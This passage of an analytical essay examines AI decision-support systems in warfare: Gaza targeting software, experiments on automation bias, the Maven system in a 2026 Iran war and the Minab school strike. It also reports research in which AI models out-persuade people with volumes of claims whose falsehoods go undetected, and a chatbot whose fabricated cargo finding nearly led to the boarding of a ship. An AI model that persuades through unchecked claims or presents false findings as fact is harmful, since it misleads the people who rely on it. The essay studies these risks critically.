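### Whether the destruction would have been lower

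Shereshevsky does not settle whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without such systems. In Gaza, the army turned to the Gospel when its existing target bank began to run low. Two people familiar with the operation told the Post that AI helped the army keep up the pace of strikes. Without the software, officers would probably have had to slow down or choose targets on weaker grounds.

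Without Lavender, officers might well have chosen targets on weaker grounds. One officer told +972 Magazine that the army bombed evacuated high-rises purely for "deterrence", and that he considered attacks on junior militants more ethical than that. B. said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The order accepting up to 20 civilian deaths came immediately after the Hamas attack, about two weeks before the army reportedly let officers adopt Lavender's lists freely.

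The officers' accounts of the timing are hard to reconcile. One officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two, which would put most of it before that approval. Another said that a few weeks into the war, the tracking lists expanded to everyone Lavender had marked. It is therefore impossible to say how many of the roughly 15,000 Palestinians killed in the first six weeks died in strikes that began with a Lavender score.

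In *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, the monitoring group Airwars documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, but casualty counts do not show how the army chose its targets. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) note in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that researchers without privileged access can rarely identify what part software played in a particular use of force.

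Supporters of the technology expect it to save lives by shortening wars. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America made this case to the Post in December 2024, when the war had already lasted more than a year. That length gives his argument little support, though the war might have lasted even longer without AI.

E. said the army stopped bombing junior militants mainly to save munitions for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. If so, once the software had given the army more targets than it could attack, the supply of bombs became the practical limit.

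## Experiments on whether people defer to machine advice

An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds, as one Israeli officer said he did with Lavender's suggestions, may trust the software too much or may have no time to check it. Outsiders can't tell from reports from Gaza which explanation is right, because they don't know which suggestions were wrong. Researchers can get closer to an answer with an experiment, in which they decide in advance when the machine will be wrong and then see who follows its advice.

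### Pilots, pathologists and prescribers

In 1992 the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist told them to shut down the wrong engine, and 75% did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted it. Among pilots using a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake, according to Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*

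Mosier, Linda Skitka and others later explained such errors as a way of saving effort, in which people accept the machine's cue instead of looking for information themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues call this weak automation bias. In the strong form, people look at the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. Giving pilots a reason to check their instruments addresses only the weak form, because a pilot who has checked them and still deferred needs a reason to trust his own reading.

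An experiment with 28 pathology experts comes close to the strong form. The experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 cases they dropped their own estimate for a conflicting one from the software. The change helped in 29 cases and replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one in 38. Time pressure made these mistakes larger but not more common.

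It is unclear whether this was bias. A pathologist who doubts her own estimate has good reason to give weight to software that is usually right, and she will sometimes abandon a correct answer as a result. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that the test is whether she relies on the system more than its performance warrants, however unsure she feels. The experts did slightly worse by deferring, which suggests bias by that test, but the difference was nine cases and could easily be chance.

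Wrong advice also misled 120 final-year medical students who used a simulated prescribing system. In the simpler scenarios, it raised errors of commission by 65.8% and errors of omission by 33.3%, compared with no advice.

Better software may not solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues report that a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found more errors of deference when people used an aid that was consistently very accurate than when they used one whose accuracy varied. Suppose a program is wrong in ten of every 100 cases and a wary reviewer catches eight of the errors, so two get through. If a better version is wrong in only five cases, but the reviewer has stopped expecting mistakes and catches just one, four get through. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is close to the one in Athey and colleagues' model, where a person's effort falls as the AI improves.

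### West Point cadets and the public

Much of the older evidence comes from cockpits and hospitals. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military task. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's by the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each.

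In most rounds, an adviser then offered an answer, and participants could keep or change their own. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still in training, and whether its answer was right.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after receiving the algorithm's advice. The chance was 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. These figures include changes that improved the answer, so they measure reliance on the algorithm rather than error.

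In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To study mistakes, they used only the easier rounds with algorithmic advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer.

| | West Point cadets | Matched public |
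|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Recorded as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The percentages in the second row understate how often wrong advice succeeded, because they are shares of all the counted trials, and the algorithm was right in about half of those. The last row covers only trials with wrong advice and is adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI. The cadets' uncertainty range is wide, from 4.4% to 12.1%, but it does not overlap with the public's range of 15.0% to 21.3%.

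The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret because Kahn and colleagues count advice as followed only if the person changed their answer to match it. A cadet who was already right and kept her answer after receiving correct advice would therefore count as having rejected it. The totals suggest that this happened often. The cadets faced 1,180 easier rounds, and an algorithm should have advised them in about 524. The table includes 516, so many of those must be rounds in which the cadet and the algorithm agreed. The advice was correct in roughly 258 of the 516. The cadets had got 77% of their practice rounds right. At that rate, correct advice would have contradicted them only about 60 times, but the paper records 229 rejections.

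The experiment is therefore much better evidence about wrong advice than about algorithm aversion. It does not show that either group rejected good advice more readily than it accepted bad advice, although Kahn and colleagues draw that conclusion.

The study also cannot show why the cadets resisted wrong advice better. The matched public got only 52% of practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The statistical adjustment may not remove all of that difference. The public also answered in 2022 and the cadets three years later, when AI was much more familiar. The study did not measure errors of omission because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

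Cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser had been tested (8.5% of the time) than when it was still in training (4.6%), while the public barely distinguished between the two. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible for an officer, but it could not help in this experiment because the researchers made the tested advisers wrong as often as the others. The experiment also could not reproduce the condition Lyell and Coiera found most dangerous, months of work with software that is nearly always right, because participants had only ten rounds with an adviser that was right half the time.

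### Decisions to shoot

Identifying an aircraft is a question of fact. Two other experiments asked military personnel whether to use force.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian trainee officers short films in which a stranger approached friendly troops. The trainees controlled a gun with a mouse and could fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some films carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions.

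This is only partly reassuring. In one set of films, the trainees made far more mistakes when the stranger carried a camera instead of a rifle, shooting people they should have spared. Accurate labels did not measurably help them. The researchers had warned the trainees that labels might be wrong, which may explain why they relied on their own eyes. With a sample of 81, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

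An officer deciding whether to bomb a house usually can't see the evidence so directly. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky replicated the interface of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Participants assessed proposed strikes based on intelligence from either human officers or the software. They were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from people, especially when the strike would cause a lot of civilian harm. The gap disappeared when the researchers supplied more detailed information.

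Shereshevsky concludes that the study found no evidence of automation bias in this setting, but he cautions that it is one study with clear limits. The result counts against the assumption that soldiers automatically defer to a machine. But whether the gap was an error depends on how reliable each source was.

The effect of the extra detail is ambiguous for the same reason. The abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) describes the result as more thoughtful evaluation of the software's recommendations, but it could also just be more trust. For example, of 100 recommended strikes, 80 might be sound and 20 might be mistakes.

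| | Sound strikes approved | Mistaken strikes approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little information | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| More information, better judgment | 66 | 4 | 70 |
| More information, only more trust | 56 | 14 | 70 |

Approval rises from 60 to 70 in both of the last two rows, but mistaken strikes fall by two-thirds in one and increase in the other. To distinguish these two cases, researchers would need to include recommendations they knew to be wrong and check whether the extra information helped people reject those in particular.

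An older experiment gives reason to suspect that trust explains at least some of the change. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues told participants that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had. When the researchers also explained why the aid might err, participants trusted it more, according to Jovchevski and colleagues.

### Fatigue, volume and orders

The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the cadets received a little course credit for taking part and lost nothing by disagreeing with the algorithm. By contrast, an intelligence officer in the third week of a war is tired, has a queue of cases and answers to a superior who wants results. In Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026), a former senior military official says that forces typically get through their prepared targets in about two weeks, after which commanders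 demand more. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that targeting with AI may outpace people's ability to check it.

Even if officers remain as careful as the cadets, they will act on more mistakes as the number of recommendations grows. If software makes 1,000 recommendations a day and 5% are wrong, people who follow wrong advice 8.3% of the time will act on about four mistakes every day. At the public's rate of 18.2%, they would act on about nine. Both figures are probably too low for a long campaign, because they are calculated as if people gave the last case of a shift as much attention as the first.

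Rank is also missing from these experiments. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about hypothetical AI systems for strategic decisions. They said they would trust a system more if it was precise, served non-lethal purposes, left people some control and was subject to international oversight. But these officers will set the rules for everyone below them. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, points out that leaders create a culture that shapes how their subordinates use AI. For example, a lieutenant may privately doubt a recommendation that his colonel expects him to approve.

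Sometimes a rule pressures people to defer to a machine. Kahn and colleagues warn that if standing procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting harm comes from a decision by leaders, not from the operator's bias. Civilian professionals face similar pressure. In a survey cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, Canadian judges and lawyers did not think risk-assessment tools were especially reliable at predicting offenders' behaviour, but still preferred to use them because this lowered their own professional risk. American doctors who depart from a prescription-monitoring system called NarxCare may attract attention as "overprescribers" and could lose their licences.

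People in these positions can know that the machine may be wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues therefore argue that, to the extent that officers had no time to verify Lavender's targets, their rushed approvals were a misuse of the system rather than automation bias. A low rate of bias in a laboratory would not prevent such misuse. The finding of aversion among Israeli personnel is also compatible with the reported approvals in Gaza, because soldiers who distrust software can still obey an order to accept its lists.

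The replica experiment also differed from the war in that participants knew whether the intelligence came from a person or from software. Israeli commanders often did not, and those who didn't know that software had contributed to the advice could not show aversion to it for that reason. None of these experiments tested whether people notice an option that the software has left out, which is the problem that Talbert's *The Triage Trap* (2026) describes.

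### Advisers that can argue

The advisers in the aircraft experiments gave a one-line answer. Current systems can explain a recommendation, answer objections and keep going for as long as the user does. Four experiments with 6,923 people, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), measured how much difference this might make. Models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 competed with human persuaders to change people's views on British policy questions in text conversations.

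The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. In another experiment, an AI system and professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, people who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, and people who talked to the fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

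Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the advantage to the quantity of information. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were almost entirely unable to tell when a conversation contained more falsehoods.

This is relevant to the Israeli experiment. If additional claims persuade people whether or not they are true, people may approve more of a targeting system's recommendations when it supplies more detail, without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

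The participants were online volunteers discussing public policy, so the size of the effect may not carry over to officers reviewing a strike. The researchers had also instructed the models to persuade, which a planning tool would not normally be told to do. Most of the effect had faded when the researchers asked again in September 2026, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people first tested five to ten months earlier. But only the immediate effect matters for a decision that an officer makes during the conversation.

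### Training, answering first and friction

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' better results. This is plausible, but they did not assign training at random, and the cadets differed from the public in too many other ways to isolate its effect. After controlling for cadet status, they found that people who knew more about AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice. The earlier survey suggests that a short course might even backfire, since people with a moderate background relied on the algorithm more than those with almost none.

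Job experience does not reliably keep people from relying too much on machines. Mosier and colleagues found in 1998 that experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones. In a later study of mammograms, wrong AI advice made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate. Practice at spotting the machine's mistakes, which the Patriot crews of 2003 lacked, addresses the problem more directly than general lessons about AI.

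A second remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. The aircraft experiments did this in every round, so they cannot show how much it helps. The pathologists also gave their own estimates first and still replaced 38 correct ones. In a game that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, players judged how likely a partner was to cooperate, and some then received advice. Among players who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% of those without advice cooperated, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate labelled "AI". The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

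A different benefit of recording people's answers before they see the machine's is that the organisation can later count how often they changed a right answer to a wrong one, as the pathology researchers did. But the method requires a person who can form an opinion without the machine, as an analyst can when judging a photograph before seeing the software's label. Nobody can go through data on 2.3 million people and name the likely militants before Lavender does, so the most an army could do is have an officer assess the evidence on each person without seeing the score.

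The third approach adds deliberate friction. Hackenburg and colleagues tested a version of it by limiting the AI to the debaters' pace, with replies of about 55 words after a delay of about 92 seconds. The AI's claims fell from 37 to 12 per conversation, and its advantage over coached debaters disappeared. However, the limit weakened the AI's influence in general, and there is no reason to think it blocked bad arguments more than good ones.

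Jovchevski and colleagues propose slowing users down more selectively, with "reflection machines" that prompt them to think again and "defeaters" that give them reasons to doubt a recommendation. These should work better on people who never looked at the evidence than on those who looked at it and deferred anyway. They also take time, and a commander who bought the software for its speed will be tempted to switch them off.

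Heng looks beyond the individual user and argues that governments also need internal audit trails and people whose job is to challenge assumptions. Experiments on single volunteers cannot test these proposals. Kahn and colleagues suggest using teams in a laboratory to study the effect of orders to trust an algorithm. An army could go further in its own exercises. It could plant recommendations it knows to be wrong, late in a long shift and with a superior asking for more targets, and count how many its officers catch.

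## The Maven system in the 2026 war with Iran

US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the American and Israeli war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Their officers used the Maven Smart System, decision-support software from the data company Palantir that finds targets, ranks them and recommends ways to attack them. Maven is officially advisory because human officers, at least in principle, review every target before a strike.

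### From sensor data to a proposed strike

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. Palantir has since built it into a system that covers most of the steps between spotting a possible target and attacking it. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that commanders previously had to consult eight or nine systems.

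An officer can ask Maven for a list of targets of a certain kind, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, ranked by strategic importance. Once the officer picks a target, Maven identifies the unit best placed to strike it and suggests a direction of attack and the weapons to use. The officer selects a plan by clicking on it. After the attack, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

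Parasuraman and colleagues separated four kinds of work. Maven does much of two of them, acquiring and analysing information, and helps with a third, choosing an action. The officer still chooses, but somebody had to decide what "strategic importance" would mean in the ranking.

Accounts differ on how much of this work was done by Claude, Anthropic's language model, which was added to the system in late 2024. Klare describes the combined system as generating and ranking target lists. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, calls Claude an additional reasoning layer within Maven. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role, scanning documents and summarising the relevant ones.

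Even the smaller job gives the model some influence. If an officer reads a half-page summary of a 40-page file on a military base, the model's summary in effect determines whether she sees a line about a school on the site. Claude was not the only language model used in the war. Akram-Boshar (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* that the US government said in a court filing that it had used Elon Musk's AI to enable strikes on Iran. Anthropic later lost its military work in a dispute over how the Pentagon could use its models.

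Some of the gains from AI had little to do with choosing targets. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited it with cutting the time to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. People can fully state the goal of warning a crew about a missile battery, and a late warning has no advantage over an early one. The value of speed is harder to judge when AI produces a list of places to bomb.

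### How much time each target received

The table combines figures from Brennan, Klare and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The daily averages are calculated from the totals.

| Period | US targets struck so far | Average per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| By 11 March | 5,500 | About 410 |
| First 38 days | More than 13,000 | About 290 |

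One officer approving 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have 86 seconds for each, though no officer is reported to have worked this way. Fifty officers splitting the 1,000 targets and working 12 hours each would have 36 minutes per target. Planners had also prepared many of the targets long before the war, so much of the checking should already have taken place.

For a target of that kind, the time spent on final approval may matter less than how long ago someone last examined the site. A careful file from 2012 can mislead an officer who has half an hour to read it. Final approval is then the fastest step and the least able to reveal the mistake, because the officer is reviewing a description of the site rather than the site itself.

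### The school at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran, stood in the same walled compound as a base of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces. The building had belonged to the base until the authorities fenced it off and turned it into a school more than a decade ago, according to the Associated Press's reconstruction of the attack, *As the Pentagon stays quiet*. Bombs began to fall on Tehran at about 9:40 on the first morning of the war. Teachers called parents to come and collect their children, and some children were still waiting when missiles hit the compound and the school collapsed.

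Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded after at least two missiles hit the school and a pharmacy next to it. The group has identified 123 of the dead as children, all aged 13 or younger.

The US military had information that could have prevented the strike. A US official told the Associated Press that one of its analysts had identified the building as a school as early as 2019, but the people who developed targets never learned of it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that investigators found the central failures were the analyst's missed note and computer systems that did not exchange information.

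The error then went uncorrected despite several opportunities to catch it. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of possible targets that people have compiled over decades and military lawyers examine. Reviewers normally look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can request a pixel-by-pixel software comparison of old and new satellite images. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone requested one for Minab, where the images showed new walls and a separate entrance.

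Three sources told CNN that senior officials bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that this contributed directly to the strike (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). If the sources are right, people knew about this kind of error but not which targets it affected.

Staff cuts removed another check. In 2022 Congress directed the Pentagon to create a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which worked on updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other sites that American forces must not strike. That work stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth slashed the office. A former official told the Associated Press that the bombing followed naturally from such changes. But Wes Bryant, who joined the office in 2024, said the list was already well known to be out of date then. Nobody can say whether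 the staff would have reviewed the Minab site before the bombing if their work had continued.

Checking old files again would have taken fairly little time. Suppose 300 of the first 1,000 targets had not been examined for five years, and an analyst needed half an hour to compare satellite images of each site and search for it online. That is 150 hours of work, or about two days for ten analysts. If a fixed site had been on a list for years, analysts had plenty of time to do this before the war. The United States also chose when to attack Minab, whereas the crew of the Vincennes could not have postponed the airliner's approach.

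### Human error or too much trust in software

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and others familiar with the bombing campaign, blamed the human analysts who had compiled the target list and failed to notice or record that part of the base had become a school. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer comparison of images or an internet search could have revealed the school. A scan of Iranian business listings did reveal it. Officials who spoke to The New York Times in March also thought that new technology was an unlikely cause.

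Bloomberg published a different account in September. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review described a cascade of preventable failures, including overreliance on Palantir's AI technology (Torpey, 2026, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*). They also said that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school.

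These accounts can largely be reconciled. One person can make a clerical error by leaving a wrong entry in a database, and another can fail to question it years later because it appears in a system that seems to have checked everything, which would be automation bias. Bloomberg's sources took part in the review and spoke six months after Albergotti's, so their account deserves more weight on whether automation bias played a part. It does not contradict his account of where the wrong information came from.

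The accounts conflict about the target list. Albergotti thinks the compound was probably on the list that people had compiled over decades. Klare writes that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Both could be true if Maven built its list for the day from the older one. An officer might then have assumed that someone had recently confirmed the site because it appeared on a new, ranked list, when the software had only copied the old description.

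The word "overreliance" could cover that mistake or several others. Officers might have skipped a manual check because they thought Maven had done it, or they might have had more proposed targets than they could examine. A warning beside every old entry could help with the first problem but would make the second worse, because someone would have to look into each warning.

Public debate has been dominated by the question of whether an AI system mistook a school for a military target. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) describe this question as narrow in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*. It is narrow partly because the software could have contributed to the mistake even if the answer is no. A clean, up-to-date display can make old information look current without introducing any errors.

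Figures on Maven's accuracy don't help much either. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data published in 2024 showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. Those figures are old, and they measure how well the software recognises things in images. At Minab, the building was exactly where the file placed it, but its use had changed.

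David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). He is probably right, but that only establishes who held formal authority. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, real authority lay with whoever or whatever caused the site to be labeled "base" in the file and no one to check further.

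Palantir has begun to stress civilian protection. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) links this to the challenge the company faces in a divided Washington. The software could plausibly improve protection, since it already merges data for targeting and could also merge records of schools and hospitals. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that militaries rarely ask for such features and so do not get them.

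The Pentagon could resolve much of this dispute by publishing its review. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Hegseth had said the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right", and President Trump said he had not read it and did not think the United States was responsible. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released it. By contrast, after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Defense Department accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

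### A vehicle that people had missed

Maven's contribution is easier to trace in a 2019 attack during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) reports that most American surveillance was focused on Baghdadi's compound when Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat. He told NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press.

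The software correctly detected a vehicle but could not determine why the men were driving there, and the commander had little time during the raid to find out. Without Maven, he would probably not have known about the vehicle and would have had no decision to make. By contrast, an army without AI could easily have had the Minab compound on its target list.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. Shabibi argues that there is no evidence that Maven has reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate. This is a weaker claim than the headline, which links the arrival of AI to a rise in civilian deaths. Deaths also depend on where a war takes place, how long it lasts and what risks commanders accept, so a rise after the military adopted Maven would not show that Maven caused it.

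Lewis thinks the choice between human and machine matters less than whether anyone checks the results afterwards. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody questioned, and software that copies existing procedures can repeat those assumptions faster. A check after a strike cannot help its victims, but it could lead analysts to re-examine every other target with a file of the same age, provided they hear about the error quickly. The American officials who knew about Minab within hours had the chance to do this on the first day of a campaign that went on to hit 12,000 more targets.

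### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept the ship, CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Armed Americans were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and called the operation off.

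Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as an official intelligence report, and sent it out.

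That second step may have done as much damage as the first. Readers who know how chatbots fail would treat a chatbot's answer with some suspicion, but the standard format suggests that a trained analyst has weighed the sources. Each officer who passed the report on could reasonably assume that someone earlier had checked it, much as the air warfare adviser on the Vincennes trusted the men who reported to him.

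The chatbot supplied one false claim, but it had no authority over the ship, and nothing suggests that it recommended boarding. Given the military's existing rules and fears, a ship carrying nuclear components to a war zone leaves officials with few acceptable choices. A system that only makes predictions can therefore come close to determining an action when everyone already agrees on what to do if the prediction is true.

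The human check worked here, though very late. This was probably in part because boarding a Chinese ship was rare and obviously risky, so it attracted senior attention. The compound at Minab was one of more than 1,000 targets that day, and nothing in its entry marked it as unusual. People seem to scrutinise a recommendation more when it is unusual and risky than when it resembles many earlier ones, which makes routine cases harder to protect.

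The account rests on four anonymous sources, one of whom called the report "entirely false", according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The case also does not show how often such reports go unchallenged, since a false report that nobody caught would not have been reported as a close call.

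A label showing that a chatbot had identified the cargo would have been an easy safeguard to add. Readers could then have asked for the manifest itself before anyone launched an aircraft. But the label would stop being useful once most reports carried it.

### Thirteen thousand targets and no settlement

The errors at Minab and over the Chinese ship were errors of fact, but a campaign can also fail even when it hits its intended targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), a Newsweek analysis published nearly nine months into the war, compares the number of targets struck with what the United States had gained.

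| What commanders could count | What the war was meant to change |
|---|---|
| More than 1,000 targets struck in 24 hours, and Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei killed | Khamenei's son leads Iran |
| More than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days | No nuclear deal by mid-June |
| A target list "mostly exhausted" by July | In November, Iran was still attacking US forces, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively blockaded |

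The number of targets struck is a clear example of a measured goal. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Newsweek that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. The systems do not assess whether more strikes lead to victory. He thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of the bombing with military success and were surprised when the war did not go as they expected.

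Counting targets also hides diminishing returns. Suppose the first 2,000 strikes destroy 60% of a country's missile launchers and the next 11,000 destroy another 20%. The second group accounts for 85% of the strikes but only a quarter of the launchers destroyed. A daily total of targets struck would not show this, and even the number of launchers destroyed would not show whether the other government was any closer to an agreement.

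Khamenei's death shows the same gap for a single target. He would be near the top of any list of senior commanders and leaders ranked by importance, but that ranking could not settle whether to kill him. The decision depended on who would replace him, whether the successor would be readier to negotiate, and how much risk Washington would take to find out. The first two are predictions with very few past cases to base them on, and the third is a political judgment.

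Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, gave a more favourable verdict. According to Brennan, he believed the United States had met its military objectives in under 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to project power and threaten the region. This could have been true in April even though Iran was attacking again in November, because Iran could have rebuilt that ability in the meantime. But Cooper was judging the task assigned to the military, and such tasks usually cover only the part of the goal that someone has managed to write down.

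Trump's own goals were broader. In June, *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* (Turse, 2026) concluded that he had achieved none of his stated goals. A few days later, *Trump Celebrates Achieving Absolutely Nothing in Iran*, also by Turse, described the end of the fighting as a return to the prewar position, with the strait open and no nuclear deal. Turse is a harsh critic of the war, and a supporter could reply that a weakened Iranian military was worth something. On that view, the value of the campaign depends on how much weight each aim deserves, which cannot be determined from the count of targets.

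Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely did what people had programmed them to do, which suggests that the strategy failed rather than the AI. The United States also had overwhelming firepower in Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq without getting decisive results. When Cooper reported in July that his list of targets was nearly used up, O'Connor was reminded of similar remarks by General Curtis LeMay about Korea and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld about Afghanistan, neither of whom had Maven. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, likewise treats Iran as another failure of strategic air power, this time with help from AI.

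This history makes the strategy the better explanation. If bombing alone does not make a government agree to terms, using software to bomb faster will not either, and ranking the same targets differently probably would not. Newsweek's headline is misleading in this respect, because nobody had asked the AI to end the war.

The software may still have made a poor strategy more attractive. It produced quick, impressive results that leaders could announce every day, while nothing comparable tracked Iran's willingness to settle. It also removed delays during which officials might have reconsidered. At 100 targets a day, American forces would have needed until early July to strike 13,000, and Washington could have watched Iran's reaction for months before most of the bombs fell. But Iran could have used those months to hide its launchers and fire back, so the slower war might have been worse for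 everyone. No one can test which would have been better, and Feldstein's view that leaders mistook speed for success is an informed opinion. It fits the argument about Gaza that an army loses a source of restraint when targets are no longer scarce.

Designers might have given Maven a better goal, such as ranking targets by how much each strike would help keep the strait open and bring about a nuclear agreement. But that ranking would have required evidence of how Iran's leaders respond to particular losses, and there is little of it. It would also have required a decision about how much shipping Washington would risk for a stricter agreement, which was a choice for elected leaders.

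An adviser could have been useful in a more modest way, by reporting that the last 1,000 strikes had produced no visible change in Iran's behaviour. Officials could then have asked whether to continue. The clearest signal of that kind came instead from a commander, Cooper, who told the White House in July that he was running out of targets. By then, more than three months had passed since the 13,000th strike.

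## Financial crises: which decisions a central bank could delegate

Central banks also have a goal that nobody has managed to write down in full. They are expected to keep the financial system stable, but when a large bank is about to fail, somebody still has to decide which losses to accept, whom to rescue and which rules to suspend. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2022) ask how an AI system told to keep finance safe should trade off losses to richer and poorer people, a question governments rarely answer in advance.

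### A rescue that needed new law

In March 2023, customers lost confidence in Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank. Over a single weekend, the Swiss government used an emergency ordinance to let UBS, a rival bank, take over Credit Suisse without a vote by either bank's shareholders. Credit Suisse's shareholders still received about 3 billion Swiss francs, while investors who held about 16 billion francs of its riskiest bonds got nothing, although bondholders normally expect shareholders to lose everything first.

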